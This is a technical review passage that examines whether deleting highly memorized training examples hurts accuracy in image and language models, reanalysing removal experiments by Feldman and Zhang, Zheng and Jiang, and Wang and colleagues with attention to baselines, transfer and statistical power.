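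This is the memorization score with a test image *j* in place of the second *i*, and computing it requires no further training runs. They then kept the pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image has a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Pairs | Different test images in the pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
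|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has few pairs, as the theory suggests, because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. On the other two datasets, nearly 90% of the affected test images depend strongly on a single training image. This matters for the claim that memorization is necessary because a learner can't distinguish the only example of a useful subpopulation from an outlier.

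Few of the pairs are likely to be due to chance. Feldman and Zhang selected pairs on CIFAR-100 twice, from separate sets of 2,000 models, and about 82% of each selection also appeared in the other.

They then deleted the 964 training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, 1.9% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, a loss of 2.54 points. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for 2.38 of those points. The other 9,112 test images contributed only about 0.16 points, within one standard deviation of zero.

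This is much stronger evidence for the theory than the bulk comparison. If the network had learned something general about class boundaries from the deleted images, the loss in accuracy should have spread over many test images, but it didn't. The loss is also large for the number of images deleted. In the conference version of the paper, where it is 2.46 points, Feldman and Zhang compare it to the effect of removing 11,000 random images, more than eleven times as many.

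They selected training images because those images helped particular test images, and then measured the damage on the same test images, so some damage was guaranteed. Retraining also showed two things that the selection rule did not guarantee. The separate influences persisted when all 964 images were missing at once, and deleting those images had almost no effect on the rest of the test set.

Of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images that scored above 0.25 for memorization, only these 964, about 5%, have a partner in the test set. The other 95% may still be useful, because the test set is small. A subpopulation with a frequency of 1/50,000 has an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images, so if all the memorized images came from such subpopulations, about 18% of them would have partners. By this rough calculation, the observed 5% would fit about three in ten memorized images being useful.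 The true share could be higher, because the calculation ignores influences below 0.15, or lower, because some of the pairs are artefacts of how the dataset was assembled.

Those artefacts are near-duplicates, which could also explain some of the benefit. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found duplicates in the training set for 891 of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images. Feldman and Zhang acknowledge that pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of the influences are below 0.4, and the images in those pairs usually look very similar but come from different sets of photographs.

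They report the targeted deletion only for CIFAR-100. If accuracy on ImageNet's paired test images also fell by 27 points on average, total ImageNet accuracy would fall by about 0.8 points. So, at least at this threshold, a much smaller share of ImageNet's test set than of CIFAR-100's seems to depend on single training images.

### The same test on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the bulk test on three language tasks. The first was to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2, 6,920 training sentences). The other two were to decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and to sort questions and answers into ten topics (Yahoo! Answers), each with a random sample of 10,000 training examples. For every task, they fine-tuned the last two layers of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

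To avoid training thousands of models, they estimated each score from one trained model with an influence function:

score of *z* = −∇P(*z*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

Here ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on example *z* with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product H⁻¹∇L(*z*) estimates how the weights would shift if *z* counted slightly less in training. Multiplying it by ∇P(*z*), the gradient of the probability the model gives to the correct label, converts this shift into a change in that probability. A high score means that the probability would fall sharply if *z* counted for less.

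The formula assumes that the training loss has a single well-defined minimum, which is not true of neural networks. Zheng and Jiang found that its scores were at least stable, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between models trained from different random seeds. In their test on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, deleting the highest-scoring images again hurt accuracy more than deleting random ones.

On SST-2, deleting the most memorized 30% of training sentences lowered test accuracy by about 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The ratio between the two drops is larger than on ImageNet, but the absolute gap is about the same, at 0.74 points. The test set has 1,821 sentences, so the gap amounts to about 13 of them, averaged over five retrainings. Zheng and Jiang report that deleting the most memorized examples also did more harm than random deletion on the other two tasks, at every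 percentage they tried. This agreement across tasks is more convincing than the size of the gap on any one of them.

They also used SST-2's labels for individual phrases to check whether the memorized sentences were atypical, which Feldman and Zhang had judged only by eye. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative review sentence are positive, compared with 36% in the most memorized tenth of negative sentences. For positive sentences, the share of positive phrases is 86% overall and 74% among the most memorized. One of the most memorized negative examples praises a film's premise at length before complaining about its clichés. In SNLI, a highly memorized example requires the model to treat "keyboard" and "piano" as equivalent, a pair that appears only twice in the training data.

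Zheng and Jiang deleted examples only from the fine-tuning data, and DistilBERT had already been pretrained on a large amount of text. Their result is about examples that teach a pretrained model a specific task. They didn't test the effect of removing memorized examples from the pretraining data.

Translation models trained from scratch give a similar result. *Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023) scored a million sentence pairs in each of five language pairs, using 40 models per language pair, each trained on a random half of the data. For English to Dutch, the study then removed groups of examples with different scores but the same amount of text, retraining after each removal. Translation quality generally fell most when the removed examples had high memorization scores and least when their scores were near zero. The study had no random deletion for comparison, but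 its results show a graded relationship that a single threshold would hide.

Dankers and colleagues also found that models fail to fit the noisiest translations even after 100 passes over the data. These examples get low memorization scores because the model does badly on them whether or not it trained on them. A list of highly memorized translations may therefore contain less junk than a list of highly memorized photographs, whose labels the networks usually do fit. Highly memorized translations are valuable, but when the researchers inserted a stray word into a training sentence, the model produced output unrelated to the source more often if the sentence had a high score.

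### When removal reaches the common examples

If researchers keep deleting examples in ranked order, they eventually run out of rare ones. Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem on SST-2 while testing a simple mathematical version of the theory in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*.

In their model, each review is a point. Positive reviews cluster around μ. Most negative reviews cluster around −μ, but a small share of them, 1 − *p*, cluster around 3μ, on the far side of the positive ones. A linear classifier has one straight boundary, so it can separate the two large clusters but misclassifies the small one. Half of all reviews are negative, so its error stays near (1 − *p*)/2 or above, however far apart the clusters are. With *p* = 0.9, that is 5%. A classifier that can fit a separate cluster for the rare reviews can bring its error close to zero if the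 clusters are far enough apart and there is enough data.

This shows that a model needs the capacity to represent a rare group, which is a weaker claim than saying it needs to memorize individual examples. The more flexible classifier is given the arrangement and frequency of the three clusters in advance, so it only has to estimate μ, which it can do largely from the common reviews.

Bolatov and colleagues compared a linear classifier on DistilBERT's frozen representations with a DistilBERT model that had every layer fine-tuned. They ranked the training sentences by Zheng and Jiang's score, deleted increasing percentages from the top of the ranking, and retrained both models nine times at each step. They reasoned that the linear classifier can't memorize atypical sentences, so deleting those sentences should reduce the fine-tuned model's advantage. The advantage did shrink slightly. After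 heavy deletion, both models became sharply worse and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the deletions had begun to remove sentences from the main subpopulations as well as from the tail.

The experiment had no random deletion for comparison, so it can't be used to calculate an extra loss. The gap might have narrowed only because having less data hurts the larger model more. Heavy deletion is a problem in other removal tests too. The further down the ranking researchers delete, the more of the damage comes from thinning out common groups, which random deletion also does. This probably helps explain why deleting about 30% of ImageNet or SST-2 produced such small gaps, while deleting a carefully chosen 1.9% of CIFAR-100 had the same effect as deleting a random 22%.

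### Memorization below the last layer

All but one of these tests measure the network as a whole, although the encoder is only part of it. The exception is the last-layer experiment described earlier, in which Feldman and Zhang found only 38 memorized images on CIFAR-100.

A lack of capacity probably doesn't explain such a low number, because the last layer alone has more than 200,000 weights for 50,000 images. The accuracies suggest a better explanation. Whole networks trained on 70% of the images reached 72.3% accuracy on the test set. Last layers trained on 70% of the images reached 75.8%, almost matching the 75.9% of the network that supplied their representations. Leaving 30% of the images out of the last layer's training therefore barely lowered accuracy once the lower layers had trained on all of them.

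The shortcut also made the influence estimates unreliable. It produced 457 pairs with an influence of at least 0.15, but in most of them Feldman and Zhang could see no resemblance between the two images.

To run a removal test on a pretrained encoder, researchers therefore have to delete images from the encoder's own training set, not only from the linear probe's data. The result also makes it plausible that encoders trained without labels memorize images in a way that affects accuracy. It doesn't establish this, because the lower layers in Feldman and Zhang's experiment learned from labels, and from the same 100 classes that appear in the test set. A self-supervised encoder has no labels to memorize, and its users often want to apply it to classes that weren't in its training data.

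## How much linear-probe accuracy is lost when the most memorized images leave the pretraining set?

In the labelled tests, researchers deleted examples of the same task that they then tested. With a self-supervised encoder, they delete images from the pretraining data and then train a linear probe on a task, possibly using a dataset of quite different images. Wang and colleagues ran this test with masked autoencoders, first on small datasets and then on part of ImageNet. They report that deleting the most memorized images always lowered probe accuracy more than deleting the same number of random ones. On ImageNet itself, the extra loss was 2.5 percentage points with 10,000 images deleted and 4.0 with 20,000. Deleting 20,000 random images would still have caused most of the total loss at that size.

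### The test on CIFAR-10

The experiment has five steps.

1. Pretrain two small vision transformers (ViT-Tiny), *f* and *g*, as masked autoencoders for 600 passes, each on its own half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.
2. Give each of the 25,000 images in *f*'s half an SSLMem score, which measures how much closer together *f* places its augmented copies than *g* does.
3. Delete the *k* highest-scoring images from that half. Separately, delete *k* random images from the same half.
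4. Pretrain a new encoder on each of the two reduced sets.
5. Freeze both encoders and train linear probes on their representations to classify CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

Wang and colleagues repeated this for six values of *k*. The last column below gives the number of images we would expect on both deletion lists by chance.

| Images deleted | Share of the 25,000 | Images left | Expected on both lists |
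|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 24,500 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 24,000 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 8% | 23,000 | 160 |
| 4,000 | 16% | 21,000 | 640 |
| 8,000 | 32% | 17,000 | 2,560 |
| 16,000 | 64% | 9,000 | 10,240 |

On all three probe datasets, encoders pretrained without the most memorized images had lower linear-probe accuracy than encoders pretrained without a random set of images. Wang and colleagues plot these results as curves without listing the values, so the CIFAR-10 test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

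The overlap between the lists limits how large the gap can get. With 8,000 deletions, each list contains about 5,440 images that the other doesn't. With 16,000 deletions, the number rises only to 5,760 because the random list now includes most of the memorized images. Both encoders get much worse between these two sizes, but the difference between them can't grow much. With 500 deletions, only 2% of the data is removed, and variation between training runs could easily hide the effect.

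CIFAR-100 and STL-10 are fairly easy tests of transfer for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, but its images come from the same large collection of tiny web images. STL-10's images are larger and come from ImageNet, but it shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues then pretrained on STL-10 and on CIFAR-100, with the same six deletion sizes and the same three probes. Deleting memorized images again lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones. This brings the total to nine combinations of pretraining and probe dataset, six of which use two different datasets. Their agreement is reassuring, but the nine results are not independent. The three probes for each pretraining dataset share encoders and deletion lists, so an unlucky list or a badly trained encoder would affect all three.

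### The test on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues pretrained a larger encoder, ViT-Base, for 300 passes on a subset of 100,000 images. They deleted 10,000 or 20,000 of these, then trained probes on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes) and Flower102 (102 kinds of flower). The accuracies, in percent with standard deviations, were as follows.

| Images deleted | ImageNet probe | Food-101 probe | Flower102 probe |
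|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.21 ± 0.98 | 58.96 ± 1.33 | 60.11 ± 1.12 |
| 10,000 random | 66.82 ± 0.77 | 56.83 ± 1.13 | 58.08 ± 0.89 |
| 10,000 most memorized | 64.33 ± 0.84 | 55.15 ± 0.96 | 56.27 ± 1.14 |
| 20,000 random | 62.88 ± 0.77 | 53.14 ± 1.21 | 55.29 ± 0.93 |
| 20,000 most memorized | 58.90 ± 1.05 | 50.07 ± 0.76 | 51.48 ± 1.01 |

Deleting the 10,000 most memorized images lowered ImageNet probe accuracy from 68.21% to 64.33%, a loss of 3.88 points. Deleting 10,000 random images lowered it to 66.82%, a loss of 1.39 points, so deleting the memorized images lowered accuracy by an extra 2.49 points. The other rows below use the same subtraction. The "random share" is the loss from random deletion divided by the loss from deleting memorized images.

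| Probe dataset | Deleted | Loss, memorized | Loss, random | Extra loss | Standard error of extra loss | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 3.88 | 1.39 | 2.49 | 0.66 | 36% |
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 9.31 | 5.33 | 3.98 | 0.75 | 57% |
| Food-101 | 10,000 | 3.81 | 2.13 | 1.68 | 0.86 | 56% |
| Food-101 | 20,000 | 8.89 | 5.82 | 3.07 | 0.82 | 65% |
| Flower102 | 10,000 | 3.84 | 2.03 | 1.81 | 0.84 | 53% |
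| Flower102 | 20,000 | 8.63 | 4.82 | 3.81 | 0.79 | 56% |

In five of the six rows, deleting random images lowers accuracy by more than half as much as deleting the most memorized ones. On ImageNet, accuracy falls by 9.3 points when the 20,000 most memorized images are deleted and by 5.3 points when 20,000 random images are deleted. Part of both drops may come from shorter training, because an encoder with fewer images also gets fewer updates if the number of passes stays at 300. This would affect both kinds of deletion equally, so it would inflate both drops but not the difference between them.

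Removing the 10,000 most memorized images lowers linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet by 3.88 points, which is between the losses from removing 10,000 and 20,000 random images. By linear interpolation, removing about 16,300 random images would cause the same loss. The equivalent number is about 14,600 for Food-101 and 16,500 for Flower102. By this measure, removing a highly memorized image lowers accuracy roughly as much as removing one and a half random ones. The difference was much larger in Feldman and Zhang's targeted deletion on CIFAR-100, where each deleted image lowered accuracy as much as more than eleven random ones.

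Feldman and Zhang's bulk test is a fairer comparison, because it also deleted images by memorization score alone. On ImageNet, deleting memorized images lost about 0.8 points more accuracy than deleting random ones, and random deletion accounted for about three quarters of the total loss. The extra loss for self-supervised encoders on the same dataset is three to five times as large. Dataset size may explain this difference, rather than a greater dependence on memorization. Feldman and Zhang trained on 1.28 million images, where a deleted image is more likely to leave a similar one behind than in a set of 100,000 or fewer.

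Removing the second 10,000 images on the memorized list lowered ImageNet probe accuracy by 5.43 points, compared with 3.88 for the first 10,000, even though the second batch has lower memorization scores. This is because any further deletion hurts more once the dataset is smaller. The loss from random deletion also rises, from 1.39 points for the first 10,000 images to 3.94 for the second. Subtracting that loss leaves 2.49 points of extra loss for the first batch and 1.49 for the second, as we would expect if the top of the ranking contained the most valuable images. But on Flower102 the second batch adds slightly more than the first, and the measurements are too noisy to establish a trend in either direction.

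### How certain is the gap?

Wang and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds. If the ± values are standard deviations over those three runs, the standard error of the 2.49-point gap is

√((0.84² + 0.77²) / 3) ≈ 0.66.

The gap is about 3.8 times its standard error, which would be very strong evidence if the standard deviations were well known, but they are estimated from only three runs on each side. A *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this and gives a 95% interval of 2.49 ± 1.83, or about 0.7 to 4.3 points. So the ImageNet result at 10,000 deletions is probably not due to chance, but the true extra loss could be under one point or over four.

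The two transfer results at 10,000 deletions are weaker because the intervals for Food-101 (−0.7 to 4.1 points) and Flower102 (−0.5 to 4.1 points) both include zero. The case for an extra loss on transfer depends mostly on the results at 20,000 deletions, where the intervals for all three datasets exclude zero.

These intervals may still be too narrow. Wang and colleagues don't state whether they trained a new pair of scoring encoders, and so made a new deletion list, for each repetition. If all three runs used one list, the standard deviations measure how much the results vary with retraining and probing, but not how much they would change with another list. That change could be large, since memorization rankings from a single pair of encoders seem to be unstable. The six rows are also not independent. The three probes presumably used the same encoders, and if the images were ranked only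 once, the list of 20,000 includes all 10,000 images from the shorter list. An extra loss in all six rows is therefore weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

### Why a loss on other datasets is more informative

A loss of accuracy on the pretraining dataset may be due to near-duplicate images. Training and test images in such a dataset come from the same source, and some test images are near-copies of training images. An encoder that memorized an unusual training photograph may do well on its near-copy in the test set without having learned anything useful for other images. Removing the photograph from pretraining would remove that small advantage.

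Near-copies can't explain much of the loss on Flower102, because ImageNet has only a few flower classes and a memorized picture of a truck has no near-copy among photographs of irises. The long-tail theory doesn't directly predict a loss there either, because it assumes that test images come from the same source as the training images. If deleting memorized ImageNet pictures makes an encoder worse at telling flowers apart, those pictures must have improved its representations of images quite unlike them.

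Most of the extra loss carries over to the two transfer datasets. At 10,000 deletions, the extra loss on Food-101 and Flower102 is about 70% of the extra loss on ImageNet. At 20,000, it is 77% for Food-101 and 96% for Flower102. The total losses are more similar across datasets. Removing the 10,000 most memorized images lowers accuracy by 3.88 points on ImageNet, 3.81 on Food-101 and 3.84 on Flower102.

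A loss this even across datasets looks like a general decline in the encoder. In Feldman and Zhang's targeted deletion on CIFAR-100, by contrast, nearly all the lost accuracy was on test images that closely resembled the deleted ones. If the same mechanism caused the loss here, Flower102 should have lost much less accuracy than ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues' account, in which a model recombines rare features that it memorized separately, fits a general decline better. So does the simpler idea that unusual pictures make a training set more varied, and that encoders learn better features from varied data whether or not they memorize any of it. Wang and colleagues report only average accuracies, which can't separate these explanations. It would help to know which test images the encoders got wrong after each deletion.

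A linear probe also measures only part of what an encoder has learned. He and colleagues found that probe accuracy and fine-tuning accuracy are "largely uncorrelated" for masked autoencoders, the only kind of encoder used in these removal tests. A four-point loss in probe accuracy could therefore correspond to a larger loss after fine-tuning, or to almost none.

### Two problems with the ImageNet figures

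Deleting the 20,000 most memorized images requires memorization scores for more than 20,000 images. Wang and colleagues describe a standard ImageNet split with 85,000 training images shared by both encoders, 5,000 candidates, and 5,000 replacements. One pair of encoders therefore scores only 5,000 images, and the paper doesn't explain where the other scores came from.

The procedure could in principle be repeated with new candidates to score more images. Four pairs of encoders would score exactly 20,000 images, but the "most memorized 20,000" would then be every scored image, so the ranking would have no effect. Scoring all 100,000 images would take 20 pairs, or 40 separate pretraining runs of ViT-Base, which is a lot for the two-GPU server that Wang and colleagues used for ImageNet.

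More likely, they split the data into separate halves, as on CIFAR-10. They say their segmentation experiment, which uses the same kind of encoder and the same deletion sizes, has a "similar evaluation setup" to the CIFAR-10 test. If so, each encoder trained on about 50,000 images, and the deletions removed 20% and 40% of the training set instead of 10% and 20%. The random-deletion results also suggest separate halves. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, deleting a random 32% of the full ImageNet lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Here, deleting 20,000 random images lowered it by 5.3 points, which is easier to explain if they were 40% of an already small training set.

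If this guess is right, the weakness of separate halves also applies to the ImageNet results, and the extra accuracy loss comes partly from removing whole groups of similar images.

The removal test's starting accuracy of 68.21% is also a problem. In their main results on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report that same accuracy for a ViT-Base encoder trained with DINO, but 60.43% for a ViT-Base masked autoencoder. Their localization study also gives 60.43% for the masked autoencoder. However, the removal test's baseline has a different standard deviation from the DINO result (0.98 instead of 1.55).

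It is also surprisingly high for the amount of training. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists the original masked autoencoder at 68.0% after 1,600 passes over the full ImageNet, or about 2 billion image presentations, compared with at most 30 million for 300 passes over 100,000 images. Probe accuracies from different papers are not strictly comparable. In *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026), for example, leaving random crops and flips out of the probe's training raised top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among the five likeliest) by more than two points. But a better probe is unlikely to make up for almost 70 times less pretraining. A subset with fewer than ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes would make the task easier and could explain the figure, but Wang and colleagues describe theirs only by its size.

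The DINO figure may be there by mistake, but replacing it with 60.43% would not fix the comparison, because deleting 10,000 random images would then have raised accuracy to 66.82%, which makes no sense. Either the removal test used a masked autoencoder trained differently from the one in the main results, or the ImageNet row came from a different kind of encoder.

This problem affects the extra loss less than the other figures. The extra loss is the difference in accuracy between two encoders pretrained with the same number of images removed, so it is 66.82 − 64.33 = 2.49 whatever the baseline accuracy was. The total losses and the random shares on ImageNet do depend on the baseline. For Food-101 and Flower102, which show no sign of a similar mix-up, the random shares range from 53% to 65%.

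### Scale and replication

These experiments are small by current standards. ViT-Base has about 86 million parameters, and DINOv3 (Siméoni et al.) has about 80 times as many. The accuracy loss could be smaller or larger at larger scale. An unusual image is more likely to have a similar neighbour in a larger training set, so removing it should matter less. But a larger set also contains rarer kinds of image, and a larger encoder has more capacity to memorize them. Feldman and Zhang found a small extra loss on the full ImageNet, which gives some reason to expect the effect to shrink, but they trained their networks with labels.

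Wang and colleagues also ran all their removal tests with masked autoencoding. It had the lowest average memorization score of the methods they compared, so a contrastive encoder might lose more accuracy when its most memorized images are removed. The list of images to remove would also differ, since memorization rankings from different training methods agree only weakly.

As of December 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication of the image-only test, at this scale or larger. The Déjà Vu test by Meehan and colleagues is independent evidence that self-supervised encoders memorize, but they didn't test how removing memorized images from pretraining affects transfer.

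The later removal tests come from the same research group and used other kinds of model. *Captured by Captions* contrasts the image-only result with its own finding that deleting a small number of memorized examples improved the accuracy of encoders trained with captions. In *MultiMem*, Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on matched sound, images and text, deleted between 50 and 700 of its most memorized examples, and continued training it on the rest for 25 passes. Performance improved when they deleted fewer than 500 examples.

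That result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because the two experiments are too different. The model had already learned from the deleted examples, whereas the image encoders were retrained from scratch without them. The model's memorization score was also different. It was based on how well an example's sound, image and text matched, and it was highest for examples whose parts had little to do with each other. Photographs in an image-only dataset have no caption or soundtrack, so the highly memorized ones can't be mismatched in this way.

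## Does the loss persist after fine-tuning for segmentation and depth estimation?

A linear probe leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so it can't repair any damage from deleting images. Fine-tuning is a harder test of whether memorized images matter, because it can change every weight and may repair that damage. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned encoders for segmentation and depth estimation, those pretrained without the most memorized images did slightly worse on both tasks than those pretrained without the same number of random images. The differences are small enough that ordinary variation between training runs could have produced them.

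### How much can fine-tuning repair?

In one study, fine-tuning almost eliminated the accuracy gap between two encoders. He and colleagues pretrained one masked autoencoder with an eight-block decoder and another with a one-block decoder. With a linear probe, the first encoder scored 73.5% on ImageNet and the second 65.5%. After fine-tuning, they scored 84.9% and 84.8%. He and colleagues explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialize in reconstructing pixels, which makes them less useful for recognition, and that fine-tuning can adapt those layers.

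A shortage of pretraining images is harder to repair with fine-tuning, at least for segmentation. In *On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pretrained encoders on random subsets of ImageNet. For an encoder with 87 million parameters, about as many as ViT-Base, cutting the pretraining set from 1.28 million images to 128,000 lowered the best ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning only from 85.0% to 83.6%, but lowered the best score on the segmentation dataset ADE20K from 49.3 to 44.2. One likely reason is that ADE20K provides only about 20,000 labelled images for fine-tuning, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million.

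On the other hand, *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?* (2021) reports that autoencoders pretrained on only ADE20K's own images segment about as well as one pretrained on ImageNet. About 20,000 well-matched images can apparently replace more than a million others. If so, removing an ImageNet image may reduce performance only slightly when the model can learn the same thing from the fine-tuning data.

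### The two experiments

Wang and colleagues pretrained ViT-Base masked autoencoders on their ImageNet subset, deleting the same numbers of images as in their ImageNet probe test. For segmentation, they attached UperNet, a network that combines features at several scales to label each pixel, and trained it together with the encoder. They made 100 passes over ADE20K, which has 20,210 training photographs of scenes and 150 classes, in batches of 16 images, for a total of about 126,000 weight updates. Pretraining took at most about 29,000 updates (300 passes over 100,000 images, in batches of 1,024 or more), though each update used far more images. The encoder therefore had plenty of opportunity to change during fine-tuning.

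For depth estimation, they fine-tuned the encoder with a UNet, a convolutional network that compresses an image and then expands it back to full size. The data came from NYU-Depth v2, a set of indoor scenes with measured distances.

The segmentation score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels correctly labeled as that class by the number that belong to the class, receive its label, or both. It then averages over classes. Suppose an image has five pixels of wall, four of floor and one of lamp, and a model labels the lamp pixel "wall" but gets the rest right.

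- Wall: 5 / 6 ≈ 0.83
- Floor: 4 / 4 = 1
- Lamp: 0 / 1 = 0

The mIoU is (0.83 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.61, or 61 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. It is this low even though 90% of the pixels are right because small classes count as much as large ones.

The depth score is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better. If the true depths of three pixels are 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 metres and the predictions are 2.1, 3.0 and 3.8, the RMSE is √((0.01 + 0 + 0.04) / 3) ≈ 0.13 metres.

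The results were as follows.

| Images deleted | Segmentation, mIoU | Depth, RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 0.289 |
| 10,000 random | 45.1 | 0.292 |
| 10,000 most memorized | 44.8 | 0.295 |
| 20,000 random | 44.4 | 0.302 |
| 20,000 most memorized | 43.8 | 0.311 |

The extra loss on segmentation is 0.3 points at 10,000 deletions and 0.6 at 20,000. On depth, the extra error is 0.003 and 0.009, or 3 and 9 millimetres if the unit is metres, as is usual for this dataset. Random deletion accounts for 50% to 63% of each total loss.

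With fine-tuning, deleting the 10,000 most memorized images hurt segmentation about as much as deleting 14,300 random images would have, and depth estimation about as much as deleting 13,000 (both estimated by linear interpolation). For probes without fine-tuning, the equivalent numbers of random images were only slightly higher. Taken at face value, these results mean that even with fine-tuning, deleting a memorized image hurts somewhat more than deleting a random one.

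Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Base for ADE20K after four kinds of pretraining, including one with labels, and the scores ranged only from 47.1 to 48.1, so a gap of 0.6 points would matter if it were real. But the score is an average over 150 classes, so a 0.3-point drop could mean that every class got 0.3 points worse or that one class lost 45 points and the others lost nothing. The second pattern would fit the long-tail theory better, especially if the class were rare. Wang and colleagues don't report results by class.

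### Could the gaps be noise?

Wang and colleagues give no error bars for the segmentation and depth scores, though they give standard deviations for the probe accuracies beside them. The scores are presumably averages of three runs, like the earlier results.

In *LUMA*, Nauen, Billimoria and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five pretrained encoders on ADE20K three times each, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation averaged 0.49 points of mIoU and was 0.54 for a ViT-Base encoder. They estimate that two runs of the same setting differ by more than 1.4 points about 5% of the time.

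With a standard deviation of 0.54 and three runs on each side, the standard error of a difference is

0.54 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.44.

The gaps of 0.3 and 0.6 are therefore about 0.7 and 1.4 standard errors. This estimate is rough because Nauen and colleagues used a different segmentation network. It probably also understates the noise, because they started every run from the same pretrained weights, whereas Wang and colleagues pretrained a new encoder for each deletion list.

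The results from Xie and colleagues also suggest that differences of this size are unreliable. In one comparison, their smallest encoder's segmentation score fell from 45.3 to 44.2 when they pretrained it on all of ImageNet instead of half, although more pretraining data should not make segmentation worse. That drop is nearly twice the larger of the two gaps in the removal test.

### The ImageNet probe on fine-tuned encoders

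Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder for segmentation or depth estimation, then froze it and trained a linear probe on ImageNet. These accuracies do have standard deviations. With no pretraining examples removed, accuracy was 69.89% after segmentation and 70.22% after depth estimation. The table shows the losses from those baselines in percentage points, and its last column gives the extra loss before fine-tuning.

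| Fine-tuned for | Deleted | Loss, memorized | Loss, random | Extra loss | Standard error | Extra loss before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 10,000 | 1.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 2.49 |
| Segmentation | 20,000 | 3.38 | 2.31 | 1.07 | 0.76 | 3.98 |
| Depth | 10,000 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 2.49 |
| Depth | 20,000 | 2.91 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 3.98 |

After fine-tuning for segmentation, the extra loss at 10,000 deletions is less than one standard error (0.58 / 0.69 ≈ 0.84). Its 95% interval, about −1.3 to 2.5 points, includes both zero and an extra loss as large as the one before fine-tuning. At 20,000 deletions the gap is 1.4 standard errors, and the interval still includes zero. After fine-tuning for depth estimation, neither gap exceeds one standard error.

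How many runs would it take to detect a gap of 0.58 points? Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain the calculation for reinforcement learning, where the same problem is common. A test has 80% power if it detects a real difference of the given size four times out of five. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number of runs on each side is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / Δ²,

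where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations and Δ is the difference to detect. Here the standard deviations are 0.92 and 0.77, which gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.92² + 0.77²) / 0.58² ≈ 34.

Detecting a real gap of 0.58 points would take about 34 pretrained and fine-tuned encoders per kind of deletion. Wang and colleagues had three, so a gap of that size would reach significance only about one time in ten. Detecting the gap at 20,000 deletions would take about 12 encoders per kind of deletion. For mIoU, using the 0.54-point standard deviation from Nauen and colleagues, detecting the 0.3-point gap would take about 51 encoders, and the 0.6-point gap about 13.

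These numbers are uncertain because they depend on standard deviations from only three runs. If we allow for the error in those estimates, the 34 could be anything from about 12 to 280. Colas and colleagues warn that small pilot studies underestimate the spread on average, which leads researchers to plan too few runs. They recommend a pilot of at least 20. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten for a paired comparison. Pairing could reduce the number of runs needed if the two encoders in each pair start from the same initial weights and their scores tend to rise and fall together, because the difference between them would then vary less.

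With few runs, a statistical test can also find a significant difference where none exists. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and got a *p*-value of 0.031.

### Did fine-tuning shrink the extra loss?

After fine-tuning, the extra loss on the ImageNet probe is between a fifth and just over a quarter of its previous size. After fine-tuning for segmentation, it is 1.9 points smaller with 10,000 examples deleted and 2.9 points smaller with 20,000 deleted. These reductions are about 2.0 and 2.7 times their standard errors, so the evidence that the extra loss shrank is stronger than the evidence that any of it remains.

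This assumes that the results before and after fine-tuning come from comparable encoders, which is doubtful. The baseline before fine-tuning was 68.21%, which already looked too high for this kind of encoder, and both baselines in the new results are higher still. If the encoders are comparable, fine-tuning on scenes would have to make the encoder slightly better at ImageNet. This is possible because fine-tuning can adapt layers that had specialized in reconstructing pixels.

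The gains for the damaged encoders are harder to believe. The encoder pretrained without the 20,000 most memorized images scored 58.90% on ImageNet before fine-tuning and 67.31% after fine-tuning for depth estimation, a gain of 8.4 points, while the undamaged encoder gained only 2.0. It's hard to see how learning the distances of walls and furniture would help that much with classifying animals and vehicles. The damaged encoder may still have held most of the information, in a form that a linear layer could not use until fine-tuning rearranged it. Or Wang and colleagues may have used different encoders or probe settings in the two experiments. Probing the same encoders immediately before and after fine-tuning would settle this.

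### Eight comparisons in the same direction

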